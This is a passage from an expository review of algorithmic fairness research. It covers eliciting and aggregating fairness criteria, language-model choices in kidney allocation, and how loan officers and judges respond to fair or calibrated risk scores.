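Twenty of the 26 participants used different criteria for different characteristics. They often chose counterfactual fairness for age and telephones, reasoning that the decision should stay the same if only that entry changed. For foreign workers, they most often chose equalized odds. Across all characteristics, participants chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, a criterion of their own 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. Nobody chose demographic parity. Most of the criteria that participants devised combined existing ones. An example for sex combined equal opportunity, so that qualified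 women as a group would do as well as qualified men, with counterfactual fairness, so that no individual woman would lose out for being a woman.

Participants also set strict limits, allowing an average deviation of 3.2% for equalized odds among foreign workers and 6% for counterfactual fairness by age. Developers commonly accept 10%, and the four-fifths rule allows 20%. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because some measure a gap between groups and others measure the share of individuals whose decision changes. Participants also did not have to give up any accuracy in return for a strict limit. The limits may be impossible to check, since the test data covered only 200 applicants. In a group with 20 good borrowers, a single decision moves the true positive rate by five points, so a limit of 3.2% can in effect allow no difference at all.

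Ten of the 26 had changed their ranking of the characteristics by the end of the session, mostly by moving one characteristic a place or two. As with the kidney choices, the judgements researchers record depend partly on when they stop asking.

The study also excluded four of its 30 recruits because they thought a fair model was one that used the right information about an applicant's ability to repay, and Luo and colleagues were studying only how people assess outcomes. Excluding them was a reasonable way to keep the analysis coherent, but it meant that the procedure could not capture their view of fairness, even though it let people design their own criteria.

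### Combining different people's criteria

A lender that has elicited a criterion from each of its customers still needs one criterion for its model. Suppose five customers compare the two models from the loan example. The equal model refuses 20% of good borrowers in both groups, while the unequal model refuses 6% in group A and 22% in group B. Three customers care only about the average, so they give the gap between the groups a weight of 0. The other two give it a weight of 1.

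| | Cost of equal model | Cost of unequal model |
|---|---|---|
| Three customers with $w = 0$ | 20 | 14 |
| Two customers with $w = 1$ | 20 | 30 |
| Average weight, $w = 0.4$ | 20 | 20.4 |

A majority vote selects the unequal model, so the two customers' concern about the gap has no effect on the choice. Averaging the weights selects the equal model, which three of the five customers oppose, using a weight that none of the five holds. The two would lose a total of 20 points from the unequal model, while the three would lose a total of 18 from the equal one. This supports using the average if we assume that a point of loss means the same to every customer, but their answers don't establish this.

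Voting on whole criteria can fail to produce a winner. For example, one customer might rank demographic parity first, equal opportunity second and predictive parity third. A second might rank equal opportunity first, predictive parity second and demographic parity third, and a third might rank predictive parity first, demographic parity second and equal opportunity third. Two of the three customers then prefer demographic parity to equal opportunity, two prefer equal opportunity to predictive parity, and two prefer predictive parity to demographic parity.

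The method of Jung and colleagues pools people's statements instead of choosing between criteria, but it can distort disagreement. If one person says that Carla should do at least as well as Dev and another says that Dev should do at least as well as Carla, a strict version of the algorithm will give both the same chance, which neither person asked for. Looser tolerances let the algorithm favour one side, depending partly on which makes the model more accurate.

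Negotiation at least lets people explain their judgements, and some of them understood the criteria better afterwards. But it also gives more influence to those who talk most, as it did in the third team, and a meeting of six people can't represent thousands of applicants.

### Language models without a written criterion

A hospital or lender could skip these steps and ask a large language model to choose. The model will have some pattern of preferences from its training, although nobody wrote it down as a criterion. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared nine such models' choices with people's. Each choice was between two patients described by age, drinking before diagnosis and number of dependent family members. The models answered the same 14 questions that people had answered in an earlier study, 60 times each.

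The models mostly chose as the majority of people did when the patients differed only in age or drinking, selecting younger patients and lighter drinkers. They matched people's choices less well on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose patients with fewer dependants, contrary to most people. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models chose patients with more dependants when nothing else differed, but departed from people's choices when age or drinking differed too. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may choose differently. A hospital that switched to a newer version could therefore change its allocation policy without anyone deciding to.

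People also disagreed with each other far more than a single model's answers varied. Across the 14 questions, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. The models rarely gave undecided answers, even when tossing a coin was an option. Dickerson and colleagues regard this as a failure to reflect the range of reasonable opinion.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because it sets one model's repeated answers against the answers of many different people. An individual is much more consistent than a crowd, and Boerstler's participants almost always gave the same answer each time they saw an easy case. Relying on one model is still a practical worry, because patients whom a minority of doctors would favour sometimes get a kidney when a hundred doctors decide separately, but may never get one if a hundred hospitals use the same model.

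Training a model further on a small number of human decisions brought its choices closer to people's and made it express indecision more often, although it still did not match human uncertainty. This training also elicits judgements, since it infers a pattern from people's answers, but it produces a large set of adjusted parameters. An applicant who thinks that $w = 0.3$ is too low can argue for a higher weight, whereas a patient who loses out to a model trained this way has no stated weight to dispute and can only estimate one by collecting enough of the model's decisions.

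## How a fair algorithm and a human decision-maker can produce unfair decisions

In high-stakes settings such as lending, a person usually makes the final decision and treats the model's output as advice. The advice can then satisfy equalized odds while the final lending decisions violate it. Dolata and colleagues conclude that making the technical part of a system fairer does not necessarily make the whole system fairer. Mathematical work since 2018 has found several ways this can happen, some of which don't require the person to make a mistake.

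### Joint optimisation

The idea of designing people's work and their equipment together comes from British coal mining. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls that in 1949 output in the newly nationalised mines was lagging behind mechanisation. New machinery had led managers to split large crews into one-man, one-task jobs under coercive supervision. But at the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire, Trist and his colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, found groups of men who swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. These men were highly productive and rarely missed work.

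Trist concluded that work can be organised in more than one way around the same technology, and that results depend on how well the technical and social sides fit together. His colleague Fred Emery argued in 1959 that equipment limits how far a workforce can regulate itself, so understanding the workforce requires understanding the equipment. Researchers in this tradition came to call their aim joint optimisation.

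Trist's best evidence is a comparison of two coal faces in Durham with the same equipment, conditions and kind of crew. Output was 25% higher on the face where the men organised their own work, and accidents, sickness and absence were half as common. This is one comparison, reported by a champion of the idea, but it isolates the effect of how work is organised quite well.

In Durham the machinery stayed the same and the men changed how they worked. Research on algorithms mostly does the reverse, taking the person's response as given and adjusting the model. Let $r$ be a rule for making recommendations, $R(r)$ the final decisions when a loan officer responds to that rule, and $V$ the value of a set of decisions, which may count accuracy, fairness or both. A developer who looks only at the model solves the problem on the left, and one who takes account of the officer solves the problem on the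 right:

$$\max_r V(r) \qquad\qquad \max_r V(R(r))$$

If the officer copied every recommendation, $R(r)$ would equal $r$ and both problems would have the same answer. Otherwise the answers can differ greatly. Suppose an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, but the officer's guess is 50%. She averages her guess with the model's estimate and lends if the result is at least 65%. If the model's estimate is the accurate 70%, the average is 60% and she refuses the loan. If the estimate is 90%, the average is 70% and she lends. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) cites research in which people often combined advice with their own view in this way.

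The best decision therefore comes from an exaggerated report, which violates calibration. The exaggeration would also stop working once the officer noticed it and gave the model less weight, so the best rule for the officer's current response may not remain the best for long. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2025) apply the same reasoning to fairness in *Algorithmic fairness as sociotechnical system*. They argue that developers who optimise fairness separately in the formal and social parts of a system will miss whatever emerges when the two interact.

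### When a rational officer overrules a fair model

The lender's model satisfies equalized odds, but 80% of approved applicants repay in group A and only 50% in group B. Suppose the officer knows these figures, sees each applicant's group and requires at least a 60% chance of repayment. She accepts the model's 50 approvals in group A and rejects all 32 in group B. As a result, 80% of good borrowers in group A get loans, compared with none in group B.

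Whether she departs from the model depends on the chance she requires. Among the applicants the model refuses, 20% would repay in A and about 6% in B, which gives the following pattern:

| Chance of repayment required | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | lends to everyone | lends to everyone |
| 6% to 20% | lends to everyone | follows the model |
| 20% to 50% | follows the model | follows the model |
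| 50% to 80% | follows the model | refuses everyone |
| Above 80% | refuses everyone | refuses everyone |

An officer who requires 40% would follow the model in both groups and preserve equalized odds. Morgan and Pass asked whether a model could be safe whatever the decision-maker wants. Their decision-maker sees the model's output and the person's group, then picks an action whose value depends only on that action and on what the person would really do. A model has "rational fairness" if, for every finite set of actions and every way of valuing them, some strategy that ignores the group is nearly as good as the best one.

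They proved that a model can combine rational fairness with approximate equalized odds only in cases they call trivial. For a yes-or-no outcome, a case is trivial if the base rates are nearly equal, or if the available information determines with certainty each person's outcome. In every other case, either the model or some rational user of its output treats the groups differently.

The theorem also puts a rough minimum on the size of the problem. With base rates of 50% and 20% and imperfect information, it implies that any model the lender could build has at least one of two defects: the rates at which it approves or refuses good or bad borrowers differ between the groups by a factor of more than 1.25, or some decision-maker could gain more than 4.5% by treating the groups differently.

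The proof uses a game with a risky action and a safe one. In the loan example, a repaid loan is worth 1 to the lender, a loan in default is worth 0, and keeping the money is worth 0.6. If the officer ignores the group and accepts every approval, her loans in B are worth 0.5 on average, 17% less than keeping the money. If she rejects every approval, she gets 0.6 in A instead of 0.8, a loss of 25%.

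She can do better by choosing at random, accepting each approval with a probability of 60%. She then averages 0.72 in A and 0.54 in B, exactly 10% below the best available in each group. Morgan and Pass remark that random choice rarely helps a person with no opponent. It helps here because she has to use one strategy for two groups that call for opposite actions. She still has a reason to look at the applicant's group, because doing so would let her gain the remaining 10%.

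That reason disappears if each output of the model is equally reliable in both groups, because knowing an applicant's group then doesn't help the officer. This condition is predictive parity, applied to refusals as well as approvals. When base rates differ between the groups and prediction is imperfect, it is incompatible with equalized odds, so the lender can remove the officer's reason only by using a model that treats good or bad borrowers differently by group.

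The lender could instead hide each applicant's group from the officer. Of the 82 approved applicants, 56 (68%) would repay, so an officer who requires a 60% repayment rate will accept all of them. But one who requires 70% will reject all of them, including the applicants from A whom she would otherwise have accepted. Hiding the group also fails if the officer can guess it from a name or an address.

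Joint optimisation is another solution when the developer knows what repayment rate the officer requires. Suppose the model used a stricter cut-off in group B and recommended 12 of its good borrowers and 7 of its bad ones. About 63% of these 19 applicants would repay, so an officer who requires 60% would accept them. The recommendations would violate equalized odds, because the model would recommend 60% of good borrowers in B and 80% in A, and a developer who tested only the model would reject this version as less fair. But the gap between the groups in the share of good borrowers who actually get loans would shrink from 80 percentage points to 20.

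In the theorem, discrimination means any use of the group, for whatever reason, and the decision-maker cares only about results such as repayment. An officer who valued equal treatment for its own sake, or who feared a lawsuit, might accept B's approvals at a loss. The theorem shows that a fair model can leave someone with a motive to discriminate, but it does not show how many people would act on it.

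### Advice that cannot widen the gap

Officers may also follow advice selectively because of prejudice, habit, sympathy or information that the model lacks. A developer seldom knows which advice they will follow before the model is in use. Ge and colleagues therefore looked for recommendations that cannot make decisions less fair than those a person would make alone, no matter which recommendations the person follows.

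They describe a person's compliance with a function $c(x,g)$, which is 1 if she adopts the recommendation for applicants of type $x$ in group $g$ and 0 if she keeps to her own judgement. A type is a combination of characteristics, such as income band and past defaults. If she would approve such applicants with probability $h(x,g)$ on her own and the rule approves them with probability $r(x,g)$, the final probability is

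$$c(x,g)\,r(x,g) + \bigl(1-c(x,g)\bigr)\,h(x,g)$$

Ge and colleagues mainly measure fairness by equal opportunity, which compares the groups' true positive rates. Suppose an officer working alone approves 50% of qualified applicants in a worse-off group and 70% in a better-off group. One model would approve 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, and another 60% in both, so each model satisfies equal opportunity on its own.

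| The officer follows the model for | Gap with the 80% model | Gap with the 60% model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 points | 20 points |
| The worse-off group only | 10 points | 10 points |
| The better-off group only | 30 points | 10 points |
| Both groups | none | none |

The 80% model would help both groups if she always followed it. But if she follows it only for the better-off group, she approves 80% of that group and still only 50% of the other. The 60% model can't widen the gap, because 60% lies between her own approval rates for the two groups.

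They call a rule that is safe in this sense compliance-robustly fair, and they prove exactly which rules qualify. For every type of applicant, the rule must approve members of the worse-off group at least as often as the officer does, and members of the better-off group no more often than she does. The rule's gap must also be no larger than hers.

If the rule raised approvals for even one type in the better-off group, an officer could follow it only for that type, and the gap would grow. If the rule never raises approvals in the better-off group and never lowers them in the worse-off group, each recommendation she adopts can only raise the worse-off group's approval rate relative to the other's. The only remaining danger is that the gap reverses and becomes large, as with a rule that approves 95% of the worse-off group and 50% of the better-off group. The limit on the rule's own gap excludes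 such a rule.

The requirement is stricter than it looks because it applies to each type of applicant separately. Suppose half the qualified applicants in the better-off group are employees and half are self-employed, and the officer approves 90% of the employees and 50% of the self-employed. Her average is 70%, as before. A model that approves 60% of each type lowers that average but raises approvals for the self-employed. If she follows the model only for the self-employed, her average for this group rises to 75%, and the gap between the groups grows to 25 points.

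A guarantee against wider gaps can also rule out beneficial advice. If the officer's true positive rates are already equal, the theorem allows only a rule that copies her decisions, because she could follow any other advice for one group and ignore it for the other. For example, if the officer who requires a 60% chance of repayment knew only each applicant's group, she would refuse everyone, since the base rates are 50% and 20%. Her gap would be zero. With the model's help, she lends to 50 people in A and nobody in B. Her decisions become less fair by this measure, although nobody loses a loan and 40 good borrowers gain one. The guarantee would have prevented those 40 loans as well as the wider gap.

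Ge and colleagues also show that three aims can conflict: safety under any pattern of compliance, equal opportunity in the model itself, and accuracy at least as good as the person's. The clearest case is an officer whose decisions are as accurate as possible but favour one group. Any model with equal true positive rates must then depart from her decisions and lose accuracy. All three aims are compatible if the most accurate rule is fair and the officer has room to improve in the right direction. When the aims conflict, Ge and colleagues suggest it may be better to give up equal opportunity in the model than safety in the final decisions. They also found that selective compliance causes similar problems for demographic parity and equalized odds.

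To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers simulated sentencing in Virginia, where courts introduced a risk tool in July 2002 to help judges identify low-risk offenders to keep out of prison. They used 22,433 sentencing decisions from 2000 to 2004. From the 15,106 made before the tool was introduced, they estimated how each judge decided alone. From the later decisions, they estimated when judges followed its recommendations. The favourable decision was a reduced sentence, and offenders counted as qualified if they did not reoffend within three years of release. The researchers then combined these estimates with different sets of recommendations and compared the results for 170 judges with what each judge would have done alone.

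| Recommendations | Accuracy | Fairness between Black and white offenders |
|---|---|---|
| The tool Virginia used | worse for nearly every judge | worse for nearly every judge |
| The most accurate rule | much better overall | worse for 54% of judges |
| The most accurate rule with equal opportunity | better on average, worse for 27% | better on average, worse for 14% |
| The compliance-robust rule | better for almost every judge | better for almost every judge, very slightly worse for 2 |

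The third row matters most to anyone who audits models in isolation. The recommendations in that row satisfied equal opportunity, but about one judge in seven would have made less fair decisions with them than without them.

The simulation assumes that judges would have followed other tools in the same pattern as the real one, which is doubtful, since people may trust a more accurate tool more. The accuracy figures depend on this assumption. The theorem's fairness guarantee doesn't, but it does require a good estimate of how each person decides alone. If the estimated probabilities are off by up to two percentage points, the final gap could exceed the person's own gap by up to eight percentage points.

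A more basic limitation is that the theorem considers only final decisions that lie between the person's own judgement and the recommendation. Ge and colleagues extend it to people who comply at random or average the two, but those decisions still fall within that range. The theorem does not cover a judge who sees a high risk score and becomes harsher than both her own first view and the tool's advice.

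Many people would also object to how the rule works. The researchers built a separate rule for each judge, so the recommendation for the same offender could depend on the judge. The rule can also make different recommendations for two people who differ only in race. Luo's participants, who often chose counterfactual fairness when they designed their own tests for a credit model, would probably have called this difference unfair even if it narrowed the gap.

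### Confidence values that conflict with the person's own

Good advice can lead to poor decisions even when everyone cares only about accuracy. Developers usually try to calibrate a model's scores, but *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports that in earlier experiments people struggled to tell from such scores when to trust a prediction, and that in some settings they decided better with uncalibrated scores. The paper offers an explanation that does not assume people misunderstand percentages.

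Suppose an officer interviews 400 applicants and forms an impression of each before she sees the score. The table shows how many of each 100 applicants would repay:

| | Score of 40% | Score of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| She doubts the applicant | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| She trusts the applicant | 20 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, because 80 of the 200 people with a score of 40% repay and 120 of the 200 with a score of 60% do. Her impressions are informative too, because 55% of the people she trusts repay, compared with 45% of those she doubts. Yet among the applicants she doubts, a higher score goes with a lower chance of repayment. This could happen if she mostly doubts people with irregular incomes, for whom a high income this year often means that their one good year is over.

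If the lender requires a 50% chance of repayment, the best policy is to lend in the top left and bottom right cells. The officer would have to accept a doubtful applicant with a score of 40% and refuse an equally doubtful one with a score of 60%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person never does this. If she would lend to an applicant, she would also lend if the score or her own confidence were higher and everything else stayed the same. The best policy that fits this assumption is to lend only in the bottom right cell, which turns away 60 good borrowers and 40 bad ones in the top left. They proved that there are infinitely many situations in which no such policy reaches the best decisions, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence is informative.

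The problem can't arise if the scores are aligned with the person's confidence. Let $h$ be her confidence before she sees the model's score and $b$ the score. Perfect alignment means that

$$P(Y=1 \mid h,b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h',b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

Alignment requires that if the decision-maker and the model are both at least as confident about one set of applicants as about another, the first set repays at least as often. The table violates this by up to 40 percentage points, because applicants in the top left repay more often than those in the bottom left, even though both have the same score and she trusts those in the bottom left more. When alignment is perfect, some consistent policy is the best possible. When it is imperfect, the best consistent policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most an amount proportional to the size of the violation.

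Calibrating the scores separately for each level of the officer's confidence fixes this problem. The officer first records whether she trusts an applicant, and the model then shows her a score that is accurate for applicants she views that way. For those she doubts, a score of 40% becomes 60% and 60% becomes 30%. For those she trusts, 40% becomes 20% and 60% becomes 90%. She can now make the best decisions by lending whenever the score is at least 50%. This technique, multicalibration, comes from research on fairness, where developers use it to make scores accurate within many groups at once. Here the groups are levels of the officer's confidence, so the scores may not be calibrated within groups A and B.

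Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the idea on 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people, who judged the period of paintings, sarcasm in online comments, the city in a photograph and whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In every task, people predicted better with the model's help than alone. Even with that help, they outperformed the model alone only in the city task, where alignment was best. This is weak evidence that alignment was the cause, because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways.

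*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a larger experiment that controlled alignment directly. In it, 703 people played a card game, 302 of them only to supply data for the repair. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red. They stated their confidence, saw an AI system's calibrated estimate and could then change their guess. Each point was worth £0.12.

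The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the worst-aligned group, the game tended to show too many black cards when the pile was redder than the AI system estimated, and too many red cards when it was less red. So if the estimate was 54% and a player saw mostly black cards, the share of red cards was probably above 54%, even though the cards she saw suggested it was lower. The largest violation of alignment was 20 percentage points in this group, compared with 6 in a group that saw an unbiased selection and 10 in one with the opposite bias.

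When players' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But these groups had also seen different cards, and comparing players according to whether their first guess was right may not remove every effect of that difference. Comparing the repaired group with the worst-aligned group is a cleaner test, because both saw cards selected in the same way. The repair reduced the largest violation from 20 points to 12, but raised the share of best final guesses by only about two points. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

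The theorem doesn't fully explain the larger difference either. The best score a consistent player could have reached was almost the same in every group, so poor alignment hardly lowered it in this game. Players with better-aligned advice came closer to that score, perhaps because such advice makes it easier to learn when to switch.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied that learning mathematically. They measured regret, the total value a learner loses over $T$ decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. With $|H|$ levels of human confidence and $|B|$ possible scores, every learner faces some situation in which regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{|H|\,|B|\,T}$. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{|H|\,T\log T}$, however many scores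 there are.

Alignment leaves the decision-maker with less to learn. An officer with four levels of confidence and 100 possible scores needs to learn only four cut-off scores, one for each level of confidence, instead of what to do in each of 400 combinations. The researchers ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Except in the income task, methods that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination separately. Alignment was imperfect in these data, but the cut-off methods need only a weaker condition, that the outcome becomes more likely as the score rises at each level of human confidence. The tests did not include human learners, so how fast people would learn is still unknown.

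This result also requires the learner to find out what would have happened after either decision, but a loan officer sees whether an applicant repays only after granting the loan. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open how much alignment helps in that case.

All of this work concerns accuracy, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that their model omits any fairness goals that decision-makers may have. Using a score better can even widen a gap between groups. For example, a loan officer who requires a 60% chance of repayment and learns exactly how reliable the lender's model is will refuse every applicant from group B.

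### What a perfect reasoner cannot avoid

Dolata and colleagues worry that people and algorithms will adapt badly to each other because only the algorithms work in mathematics. In the loan example, however, an officer's mathematical mistake can preserve equalized odds. If she mistakes B's true positive rate of 80% for its precision, she will think that B's approved applicants meet her 60% requirement and accept all 82 approvals. If her employer then teaches her to read the table of counts, the same training that improved the gynaecologists' reasoning, she will see that only 16 of B's 32 approved applicants repay. She will then reject all 32, making the final decisions less equal.

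The incentive that Morgan and Pass identified comes from the unequal base rates, so it affects even a perfect reasoner who knows each applicant's group and cares only about repayment. An officer's views on fairness can push her in the same direction. If she thinks approved applicants in both groups should be equally likely to repay, she may demand extra evidence from B's applicants until the ones she accepts repay as often as those she accepts from A.

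Selective compliance can have any of these causes, since the theorem of Ge and colleagues covers every pattern of it, whatever the motive. Misaligned confidence is a different kind of obstacle because it depends on the officer having incomplete knowledge, though she need not make any arithmetic error. An officer who knew how many people repay in each of the four cells could lend in the right two, even though her policy would look inconsistent to anyone who saw only the scores and her stated confidence.

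These results also mean that joint optimisation requires the developer to know how the officer responds to recommendations, but doesn't require the officer to understand the fairness criterion. If an officer always averages the model's estimate with her own, the developer can allow for that even if the officer has never heard of equal opportunity. Designing for a trained statistician is harder if nobody knows which fairness requirement she applies.

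The developer can't always infer from past decisions how an officer will respond to a model. An officer who is prejudiced against group B and one who has correctly worked out that half of B's approved applicants default will both reject the same 32 approvals. If the model changed so that B's approvals became as reliable as A's, only the officer who had done the calculation would start to accept them.

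## What experiments and court data show about people deciding with algorithms

Prejudice and correct calculation aren't the only reasons an officer might reject a model's approvals. She may also have misread a percentage, care about something besides repayment, or know something about the applicants that the model doesn't. If Dolata and colleagues are right, a clash between her sense of fairness and the model's mathematics should explain a good part of what goes wrong. Each possible cause should leave a different trace:

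| Possible cause | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Misread probabilities | Poor use of advice even when everyone wants only accuracy |
| A different idea of fairness | Departures that follow some fact people think relevant to what a person deserves |
| Other goals | Changes in behaviour when blame or rewards change but predictions don't |
| Bias | Different treatment, by race or sex, of people who are otherwise alike |
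| Information the algorithm lacks | Departures that turn out better than the advice |

Many findings fit more than one row, especially those from real courts.

### Young offenders in Virginia

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied how judges responded to the Virginia sentencing tool that Ge and colleagues later used in their simulation. The tool recommends diversion, a sentence without jail or prison, for nonviolent offenders who score below a cut-off. Offenders just below the cut-off closely resemble those just above it, so a difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore paid some attention to the tool, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended.

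Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the tool's introduction. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and the average sentence hardly changed. If judges had learned something useful about risk from the scores, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did.

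Judges' leniency toward young offenders partly explains the disappointing results. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them higher scores. But among offenders with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. That difference is large, given that judges diverted only 16% of high-scoring offenders and 44% of low-scoring ones. The tool's introduction raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, but would have raised it by 15 points if judges had always followed the tool.

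The judges probably knew that young people reoffend more. American courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive and seem less to blame. Judges were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges were pursuing aims other than preventing crime, though in the abstract of the version published in 2024 they write only that the departures are "suggestive of alternative objectives".

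They also tested whether judges had information about risk that the tool lacked. They built their own risk score from court records and found that it didn't predict when judges would depart from the official score. This test could not detect anything a judge learned from a witness or from watching the defendant, because their score used only recorded facts such as age, offence and past convictions.

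Of all the court evidence, the judges' leniency towards young offenders best fits the idea that people's sense of fairness conflicts with an algorithm. But the conflict was between the tool's predictions of reoffending and the judges' views of what a young person deserves, so it didn't involve a formal fairness criterion. The judges' principle would also be easy to put into a formula, for example by deducting points from the score of everyone under 23. Whether the judges made the joint decisions worse depends on the standard. They gave up some of the tool's potential to prevent crime, but anyone who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence will say they improved the decisions.

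The racial pattern is harder to defend, because judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert high-scoring Black offenders than white offenders with similar scores and recommended sentences. There was no reliable difference among low-scoring offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black offenders' sentences relative to white offenders'. Among the half of judges who responded most to the tool, that relative increase was about 17%, partly because Black offenders had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards high-scoring white offenders.

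Judges' use of the tool seems to have declined over time. In a survey, only half of them said they always or almost always considered its results. One judge likened using it to going to a psychic.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A policy change in Kentucky let researchers separate the effect of a risk prediction from the effect of a recommendation based on it. Camner McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes the state's risk score, which consisted of 12 questions worth up to 24 points. Judges learned only whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In the months before June 2011, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of these cases. The legislature then recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the method of calculating the scores stayed the same.

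In a 2025 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the cut-off for high risk. That is about 5 or 6 percentage points on a base of 16%. The estimate accounts for some judges not having looked at the risk levels before the new law required it.

Albright's most informative test covers people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors at all. Any judge could already see that they were low risk, so the tool gave judges no new information. Yet release without money bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges. Kentucky's judges are elected, and a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can now share the blame with the legislature. Camner McKay points out that mistaken detentions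 go unnoticed, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Some judges may instead have deferred to the legislature.

Something similar may have happened in Virginia with a separate tool for sex offenders. The tool could only recommend longer sentences, yet average sentences fell after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. Judges also have little time to consider what would be fair. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, puts American pretrial hearings at two to five minutes.

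In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) analysed 142,089 cases and found that the Kentucky recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had been about equally likely to be released this way.

The natural reading is that judges overrode the recommendation more often when the defendant was Black. But when Albright allowed each judge's response to the law to differ, the racial gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically reliable. Most of it arose because judges who saw many Black defendants changed their decisions less for everyone. Suppose there are two judges, and each treats the races identically:

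| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in lenient bail, for every defendant | 20 points | 5 points | |
| Where white defendants appear | 90% | 10% | 18.5 points |
| Where Black defendants appear | 40% | 60% | 11 points |

White defendants gain 7.5 points more, although someone reviewing either judge alone would find nothing wrong. Bias is still possible. Judges in counties with many Black defendants might have responded less to the recommendation because of who their defendants were, or because they expected less protection from blame there. The 2025 version doesn't mention race in its abstract or conclusion, so the recommendation's overall effect is the safer result to rely on.

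### Lay users of a risk score

Courts pursue several goals at once, but an experimenter can pay people to pursue only one. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, analysed predictions by 554 people recruited online. Each read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would be rearrested or miss a court date if released. A randomly chosen part of the group also saw a risk score. For a prediction $p$ and an outcome $y$, which is 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed court and 0 otherwise, the bonus was proportional to

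$$1-(p-y)^2$$

Someone who predicted a 30% chance that a defendant would cause trouble earned 0.91 of the maximum if he caused none and 0.51 if he did. People do best under this rule by reporting what they really believe, so they had no financial reason to be merciful or to protect themselves from blame.

People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and those who felt more confident tended to do worse. To find out how far the score moved them, Green and Chen calculated its influence for each defendant as

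$$I = \frac{t-c}{r-c}$$

Here $r$ is the score, $t$ is the average prediction by people who saw it, and $c$ is the average prediction by people who didn't. If $t$ is 40%, $c$ is 30% and $r$ is 50%, the influence is 0.50. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was Black. An influence of 0.50 for white defendants would correspond to about 0.63 for Black defendants. People were also 36.4% more likely to predict a risk above the score for Black defendants.

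Bias is the most plausible explanation for the adjustments, since participants were paid only for accuracy. Green and Chen tested the score for fairness and found it well calibrated. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the score understated Black defendants' risk because it didn't use race. The participants were not judges, though, and a judge's training or experience might change the pattern.

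Participants' opinions of the score's accuracy and fairness had no relation to how accurate and fair it was. They saw too few cases to judge either well. About 30% of the defendants in the data were rearrested or missed court, which is seven or eight in a set of 25. After splitting these by race, even a statistician would have too few to compare error rates easily. A loan officer sees many more cases but would still need someone to tally the errors for each group. So the result can't show that people judge fairness by some standard other than the formal criteria, because people who fully accepted those criteria would have failed in the same way.

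Scores can also change what people are trying to achieve. According to the abstract of an invited talk at the NeurIPS conference, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, participants who saw risk scores in experiments on pretrial release and lending became more averse to risk. Green and Chen (2020) explain in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that many public decisions have to balance risk against other aims, so more accurate predictions need not produce better decisions. A loan officer who sees a default score on every file may start to think more about default and less about what a loan would do for the applicant. She could end up stricter than both the score and her own earlier judgement, the case that the fairness guarantee of Ge and colleagues doesn't cover.

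### Radiologists and two readings of one image

People can use a prediction badly even when they don't disagree about fairness. Ge and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received predictions from AI models that were substantially more accurate than the radiologists. On average, the radiologists' diagnoses did not improve. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same image.

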